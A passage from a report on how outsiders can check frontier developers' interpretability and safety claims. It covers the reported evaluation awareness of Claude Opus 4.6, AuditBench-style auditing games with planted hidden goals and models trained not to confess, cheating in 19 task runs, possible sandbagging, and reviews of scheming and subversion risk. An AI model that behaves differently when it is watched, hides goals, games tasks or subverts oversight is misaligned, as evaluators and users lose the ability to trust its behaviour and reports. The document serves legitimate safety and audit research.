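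Gao's other reason is that future models may be very different from current ones. A trick that suppresses test awareness today might fail on the next model, and a researcher who doesn't know why it worked won't know when to expect it to fail. Gao thinks the field is making real progress, since researchers are finding simpler circuits and testing them more strictly. Part of the evidence is OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which belong to a programme that Gao helps to lead and is defending here.

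A commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected to its way of choosing projects, arguing that a plan that had to pay off within ten years might have excluded Newton and Darwin, who could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team thinks that researchers already do more than enough of it because they enjoy it, and that the next person entering the field should probably do something more practical.

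In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh makes a more specific complaint about measuring progress by results on safety tasks. A tool that translates a model's activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor, so a good score may not reflect any understanding of the model. "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric", Yogesh writes. The DeepMind team recognizes this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly on a benchmark because it catches only models that announce they are lying.

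Cammarata is more optimistic than Gao about how hard full understanding will be. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In one famous image model, for example, a single neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of this on ordinary design faults in that model. With better designs of the same size, trained on the same images, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. If language models are similar, little can be inferred from the failures of SAEs about whether people can understand the networks themselves. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and interpreting individual neurons does not completely explain what a model will do.

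Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people still work full-time on reverse-engineering models, and lists Gao, Bushnaq and Anthropic's Chris Olah among them. Nanda and colleagues, who favor a more practical approach, say they would gladly use a complicated method from this research if it worked better than simple ones on a task that matters.

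## What can be checked without access to the model?

Most of the outside researchers who influenced the laboratories worked on open models, which they could inspect freely. But developers' safety claims usually concern closed models, so how much an outsider can check depends on what the developer has released and which part of the claim is in doubt.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported on a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, NLA explanations showed signs that the model had identified the situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

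The 16% is evidence that Opus 4.6 privately recognised the test only if five things are true:

1. Anthropic followed its stated procedure, and the model really said nothing about a test.
2. The procedure gives a sensible count.
3. NLAs can report what a model represents.
4. The NLA for Opus 4.6 did so on these transcripts.
5. It detected recognition of a test, and not just a prompt that looked artificial.

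Anyone who uses the figure to discount the model's good behaviour also has to assume that the recognition affected what the model did. Different kinds of access let an outsider test different parts of this:

| What the outsider has | What they can test |
|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the count is sensible and the conclusion follows from it |
| Ordinary use of the model | Whether the model behaves differently when the task looks more realistic |
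| Released tools and open models | Whether NLAs work where researchers know the answer |
| The model's unedited reasoning | Whether it really said nothing about a test |
| Activations, read only | Whether other methods, tokens and layers give similar results |
| Activations, with permission to change them | Whether suppressing the recognition changes behaviour |
| Weights and fine-tuning | Whether a second NLA agrees, and whether NLAs can find something planted in Opus 4.6 itself |
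| Versions saved during training | When the recognition appeared, and whether the released version has it |

### What documents can settle

A careful reader can test the count with a calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as aware if any of 50 sampled explanations referred to a test. Suppose each explanation has a probability f of being a false alarm, independently of the others. The share of transcripts wrongly counted as aware is then

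1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

If the false-alarm rate f were 0.35%, or about one explanation in 290, false alarms alone would produce the whole 16%. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them, but a check of that size can't rule out such a low error rate. The result for real conversations is more reassuring because it implies that f was at most about 0.02% there. To explain the whole 16%, false alarms would have to be about 17 times as common in the coding test. That is possible, because the researchers found it hard to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe the format of a task.

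Outside researchers can also find gaps in a developer's argument by reading its documents. Šekrst and Geld worked from published material when they objected that the NLA might be detecting artificial prompts. They could show that Anthropic's experiments had not ruled this out, but they could not determine whether it was true.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger review, which had similar strengths and limits. It examined an argument Google DeepMind had published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

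DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini did not have both. The reviewers were assessing behavioural evidence rather than interpretability evidence, but they faced the same problem of judging a claim about a model they couldn't inspect.

The reviewers found that DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" or said whether "internal deployment" covered only some of its staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

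The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. These examples weaken DeepMind's premise but don't refute it. Both were accidents, and a model that caused such a failure on purpose might still need to disguise it. Knight's loss was also well below the $1 billion that the reviewers had chosen as the financial threshold for severe harm.

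Barrett and colleagues thought DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. One reason was that DeepMind hadn't shown that the model was performing as well as it could. The reviewers couldn't settle this either, because their review didn't involve running the model. They also didn't know whether DeepMind had done a fuller hazard analysis and kept it private. After about four person-months of work, they had therefore shown that the published argument was incomplete, but not whether Gemini was dangerous.

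### What ordinary use adds

Anyone with ordinary access to a model can change a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Would this change your answer?*, an AI investigator did this systematically, with 30 responses to each version of a prompt. For example, the open model Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, saying that the function randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9 when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the misleading names had probably caused it. An investigation like this costs about $1–2 and needs no access to the model's activations.

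An outsider could give Opus 4.6 coding tasks of varying realism and see whether it became more destructive as the tasks looked less like tests. They could also ask it afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that asking could lead the model to connect clues it hadn't connected before, and that a deceptive model might lie. Ordinary use can therefore show whether suspicion of a test affects behaviour, but it can't confirm the 16%.

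A description of a model's behaviour may also supply some of the leads that people credit to interpretability. *Would this change your answer?* re-examined four of Anthropic's NLA case studies, including the Russian replies and the rigged calculator. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop NLAs, so they had little reason to play down the method. Still, a correct guess may be one of many, and the NLA could save time by suggesting which one to investigate.

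### Tests with a known answer

Outsiders can run the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, but the output is hard to judge because nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model represents. Known-answer tests, often called auditing games, avoid this problem. One group trains a model to have a hidden property. Investigators who don't know the property study the model and report what they find, and the first group checks their answer. The share of hidden properties that investigators find across many such models estimates their detection rate.

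In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether teams of human investigators could discover the hidden objective of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which they had taught to exploit 47 errors in its reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Three of the four teams (75%) found the hidden objective, but with so few attempts, this result is compatible with any detection rate from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result shows that people can find this particular objective but gives very little evidence about how many other hidden objectives they would miss.

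In Anthropic's 2026 rerun with AI agents, those with an NLA but no training data found the objective in 12–15% of attempts, and those without an NLA in under 3%. Even at a 15% detection rate, a failed attempt is very weak evidence that a model has no such objective. It would lower a reader's initial estimate of 10% only to 8.6%. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise the right answer among ten reports. The test was also demanding, since an agent could notice plenty of odd behaviour and still fail to find the objective.

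Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, made such tests much easier for outsiders to run. They released 56 main test models based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They had trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

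With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. It had another AI model write many fragments of plain text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, and the continuations often revealed what the agent was looking for. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. With them, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but with the text-continuation tool it succeeded in 15. Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it produced false confessions.

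The detection rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The easiest models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. The agent's average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on these models. It was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. If a reader initially thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden behaviour, a null result would lower that probability to 5.1% at the first detection rate and 8.0% at the second. Nobody knows which kind of training better resembles how a frontier model might accidentally acquire a hidden goal, so neither figure applies directly to a real audit.

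The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent always submits ten guesses. A real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find.

*Would this change your answer?* suggests why interpretability tools helped with planted quirks but not with natural behaviour. Narrow training on one quirk leaves traces that stand out because they have nothing to do with the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is often something in the prompt, which appears in the tools' output along with everything else.

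Known-answer tests can still expose weaknesses in a specific procedure. Bazzani and Mossing used versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid a secret word. The NLA's output contained the word far more often for activations from the start of the model's reply than for those from anywhere else. For six of the words, the NLA also did better with activations from an earlier layer than with those from the layer it was trained on. If awareness of a test is similarly concentrated, a random sample of 50 tokens from one layer will often miss it, and Anthropic's 16% could be too low.

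### From open models to closed ones

If a method fails a check on an open model, that casts doubt on the method wherever it is used. Dingeto found that false details in an open-model NLA's explanations usually did little harm to its reconstructions, so Anthropic would need to show that its larger NLAs don't have this problem before anyone relied on the details of their explanations.

A method's success on an open model can't confirm a finding about a closed one. An NLA that found every secret word in Qwen3-8B could still miss Opus 4.6's recognition that it is being tested, which might be harder to detect than a secret word.

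This asymmetry suggests an argument against spending much effort on access to closed models. If a method fails public tests that are easy to run, there is no need for the greater effort of testing it on a closed model. *Would this change your answer?* supports part of this argument. Interpretability matters most for questions whose answers nobody can check, and the paper argues that a tool's failure on checkable questions is a bad sign for its use on these harder ones.

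The argument is convincing for null results from sparse autoencoders. These tools gave agents little or no help with either the AuditBench models or the altered Haiku, so an outsider who confirmed that a sparse autoencoder had found no hidden goal in a closed model would have very little evidence that the model lacked one. The argument is less convincing for positive findings, since an unreliable tool is sometimes right and other evidence may support what it finds.

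The public tests also have to match how developers use the method. *Would this change your answer?* let its tools read activations but not change them, so its negative result doesn't apply to steering experiments such as Anthropic's on Claude Mythos Preview. Access to closed models is probably most useful for methods like NLAs, which have passed some public tests and failed others, because tests on open models can't establish how far to trust them.

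### What deeper access adds

An outsider with Opus 4.6's unedited reasoning could check that the model never mentioned a test. This is the easiest part of the claim to verify and requires no interpretability, but a developer may show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning.

With access to the model's activations, an outside researcher could test the readings from Anthropic's NLA by training a simple probe for test recognition and checking whether the two agree. They could also run the NLA on genuine requests that look contrived and on tests that look natural. If its output indicated test awareness on the contrived-looking requests but not on the natural-looking tests, it would be detecting artificial style. For this comparison, the researcher would also need access to the NLA, or would need Anthropic to run it on prompts the researcher chose.

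Someone who can only read activations can't show that they cause anything. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) separates claims about association, which need only observation, from claims about intervention, which require changing something inside the model. It also describes counterfactual claims, which concern what would have happened in a particular case, such as what the model would have written about the Eiffel Tower if one of its activations had been the one it produces for "The Colosseum is in". The paper argues that researchers often make counterfactual claims when their experiments support only claims about intervention. An outsider who could steer Opus 4.6 might therefore establish that suppressing test recognition makes the model more destructive on average, but still wouldn't know whether it spared a particular file because it recognised the test.

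An outsider would need the weights, or permission to fine-tune, to train a second NLA, because Anthropic builds each one from copies of the model. If the second NLA gave 3% or 50% instead of the published 16%, the published figure would mean little. An outsider could also plant a hidden goal in a copy of Opus 4.6 and see whether an NLA found it. This would give a detection rate for the actual model, though only for a planted goal. The outsider could do this without taking the weights away, under what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run any procedure on a model but not copy it.

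Versions saved during training would add less to this example, but outsiders could use them to check whether the model Anthropic tested recognises tests as often as the one it released. Under the equal-access proposal from Apollo Research and AVERI, outsiders would generally get these versions too if Anthropic's own evaluators had relied on them.

### The security objection

Developers worry that deeper access could help someone steal or tamper with a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) assess these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on discussions with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

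They conclude that every kind of access carries some risk, since even ordinary queries can help a competitor imitate a model. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind, because someone could remove its safeguards or insert a backdoor. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

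Hurel and colleagues' risk ratings are less of an obstacle to interpretability checks than they seem. They put reading activations in the same category as reading weights, and rate the risk of theft as high largely because an intruder could copy the weights. A controlled interface could let researchers read activations without exposing the weights. Researchers could also steer a temporary, isolated copy without affecting the model that other people use.

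Hurel and colleagues favour controls matched to the risk over blanket restrictions. They suggest secure environments from which nobody can export the weights, credentials that expire automatically, and logs of each session. Most of these would be only a small burden on an honest evaluator, but the developer could use session logs to see which suspicions an outsider was pursuing.

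## Does access inside the company preserve independence?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices and internal systems. These evaluators could in principle do what critics without this access can't, such as suppress a closed model's awareness of being tested and publish the results. But the company decides who comes in and what they can see, and has some control over what they publish. The agreements differ considerably on these points, and only one is clearly about interpretability.

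### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check that a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also promised, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

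Recent accidents have strengthened the case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the one behind a breach of the AI company Hugging Face. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published a day later, warns that embedding might not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

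The first terms appeared within days of the pledges. Anthropic agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time for OpenAI to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a finding that some safety evidence is weak, because readers may be relying on that evidence in the meantime.

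### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

The team has six researchers, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

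Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified.

These are the most promising terms so far for checking interpretability evidence, since the risk teams' tools probably include some that read activations. However, an NLA's findings can depend on which layer it reads, as they did with the altered Claude Haiku 3.5. If METR reported such a result for a current Claude model, Anthropic might be able to use the architecture category to remove details another researcher would need to understand it.

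### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Goodfire, a commercial interpretability company, and three nonprofit or research groups that evaluate models.

| Assessor | Subject | What it can examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' control | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
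| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only one run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | It can't publish results on internal-only models |

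The access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says OpenAI appears to be retreating from the pledge. It also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

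OpenAI sets the limits of each assessment, but METR can choose its own priorities within the selected run. Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week assessment, which begins in early December, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, supplies the equipment and must approve the staff. But Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the details aren't settled. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it isn't paid.

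### Who gets to look at activations

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose announced task is to analyse a model's internals. OpenAI expects its own researchers to use the findings to make safety improvements, and Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

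Helping a developer debug a training run is useful, but it isn't the same as checking the developer's claims. If OpenAI later cited Goodfire's findings in a safety case, Goodfire would have produced the evidence, so somebody else would have to check it. The pilot may make OpenAI's models safer without giving readers independent evidence that they are safer.

The other three assessors have tasks closer to auditing, but OpenAI's descriptions of their access don't mention activations. This matters most for Apollo. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether:

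1. training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control;
2. evaluations can draw out attempts at subversion;
3. models attempt subversion while OpenAI's staff are using them;
4. the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The last of these is hard to settle from written reasoning alone, because a model may not write down its plans. Apollo Research could look for signs of them in the model's activations, and in May it had proposed that the minimum access for outside evaluators include activations. Apollo may still get that access, because OpenAI has promised the tools and computing power needed for independent testing. But Apollo would have more leverage if the published terms listed activations.

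Transluce may run some of its own tools on the models. This could help if those tools can read activations, because unedited reasoning alone won't show whether a model silently recognised a test.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a separate problem. Transluce will see at least one such model. If Transluce found that the model behaved well only when it recognised a test, and no released model did the same, Transluce would report this to OpenAI and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. The public would probably learn of the problem only if it later appeared in a released model or OpenAI disclosed it.

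### METR's record as a reviewer

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its researchers began working inside the company. Its reviews show what an outsider can do when it has confidential documents and the company is willing to answer questions, but they contain very little about interpretability.

The first review, in October 2025, had no interpretability evidence to assess because Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 didn't use any. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised the trials Anthropic had used to show that its audits could find planted behaviours.

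METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made two claims about its alignment assessment, which included interpretability investigations. METR agreed with the first, that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The second was that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain" and found significant problems with the reasoning.

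These doubts came from the models' behaviour. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't tested the two models in quite the same way. It also expected models to recognise Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, and asked for closer study of how this affects their behaviour. Anthropic had already used steering to try to suppress Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, but METR's review doesn't separately assess that experiment or any other interpretability result. METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

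Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's sabotage skills, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the report's other experiments. An interpretability experiment could easily have such faults too. Outsiders would need to rerun the experiment to find faults the company hasn't noticed, because asking questions only reveals the ones it has.

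METR sent Anthropic a draft of this review, and Anthropic revised its report. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the review. A reader who saw only the final documents would have thought the original report was better than it was. METR avoided this by publishing its reviews of both versions, and it recommends reading the review of the earlier one.

METR has also criticised a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This shows that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access, although the dispute wasn't about alignment.

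The October 2026 review returned to alignment, covering the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) in which the company called unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely. Anthropic gave four grounds for this, including its alignment assessment, and listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the new access, so they could check only Anthropic's account of any activation readings behind the assessment, not the readings themselves.

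In November METR published two pieces based on much deeper access, both about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This second opinion is valuable because Anthropic normally judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it isn't evidence about whether Anthropic's interpretability methods work.

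### What redactions do to a finding

METR's companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows a drawback of deeper access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

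Redactions had mattered much less before. In March, Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its report on Opus 4.6, and METR thought that publishing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied AI agents at four companies, likewise said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it noted. The subject probably explains some of the difference, because a company's research speed is more of a commercial secret than its models' bad behaviour. But evaluators who see more confidential evidence will also tend to base more of their conclusions on evidence they can't publish.

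This would be a particular problem for interpretability, where results can depend heavily on the analyst's settings, as Mahale's experiment showed. If METR reported finding no sign of deception in a model's activations but couldn't publish the layers, prompts or steering strengths it used, readers couldn't tell how much the result depended on them. They would be trusting METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is still an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. But other researchers couldn't build on the result or find its mistakes.

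The right to disclose redactions helps readers decide how far to discount a report, but they still can't know what the missing evidence would have shown. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas it has promised the embedded team that redactions will stay within set categories. If it keeps to those categories, future reports may be more complete.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But its rule about staff conversations could be more restrictive in practice, because much of what an evaluator needs to know about an interpretability result isn't written down, such as which analyses the researchers tried and abandoned. If a researcher mentioned in conversation that three other probes had given the opposite answer, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested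 to it or Apollo established it some other way. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has declined to attest.

### Vetoes

A veto is more damaging than a redaction because it can remove a whole report. Suppose evaluators complete seven favourable reviews and three unfavourable ones, and a company blocks two of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see seven favourable reviews and one unfavourable one, though every published review may be honest.

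Anthropic held a veto over METR's reviews in both March and October 2026. No evidence suggests that the veto influenced the conclusions. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and in March METR only reworded one minor point about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. Throughout the March review, METR could also say publicly that it was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. This is a good safeguard against a secret veto, though people still wouldn't know what a blocked review contained.

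In March, METR said it wanted future agreements to limit Anthropic to redactions. By October, Anthropic had accepted this for the embedded team. The pilot reviews therefore led to better terms, which is some evidence that evaluators can negotiate the terms they are offered.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent of Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

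METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem for METR's independence, and that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

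METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is the best evidence against this, but it can't rule out a subtler bias. Friends may be willing to call an argument incomplete but still find it hard to believe that a colleague misled them. They may also share assumptions about which risks matter and which methods are promising. An evaluator who believes in interpretability might not think to ask whether a word count would do as well as a sparse autoencoder. This is why researchers with no ties to the laboratories are useful, even if they never see a closed model.

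The objection about staffing is also hard to dismiss. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Six people can't read that many, so METR will have to sample them or rely on AI tools, possibly including the models under investigation. But METR doesn't need to repeat everything Anthropic does. A small team could rerun the few interpretability experiments that an important conclusion depends on.

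Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Both Amodei's pledge and Anthropic's later announcement compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Those supervisors have legal authority and the bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic has since given up the veto, but an evaluator who is free to publish any finding can still worry about losing access afterwards.

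In OpenAI's pilots, if Transluce disagrees with the company about access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee also receives the unredacted report, so at least one body that oversees OpenAI will know what the public version leaves out. But the committee is still part of the same organisation, and outsiders will have difficulty telling whether it acted on what it read.

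OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare their terms and more easily spot a company that offers unusually poor ones. But documenting a restriction doesn't remove it, and an evaluator could follow AEF-1 carefully and still be able to tell readers only that it never saw the activations.

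### No published rerun yet

No outsider appears to have rerun a developer's interpretability analysis on the same closed model and published the result. Outside researchers have mostly worked on open models, while METR has relied on documents, correspondence and behavioural tests in its published reviews of Anthropic's alignment evidence. The embedded teams have had too little time to change this. METR's team had been at Anthropic for less than two months by early December, and Transluce was just starting at OpenAI.

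A good first step would be for METR to repeat Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Mythos Preview and add the missing comparison with vectors for ordinary caution. METR would need permission to alter activations and freedom to publish its prompts, its steering strengths and the change in behaviour. Anthropic has already published a good deal about the original experiment, so it would struggle to argue that the same details about a repeat were too sensitive to release.
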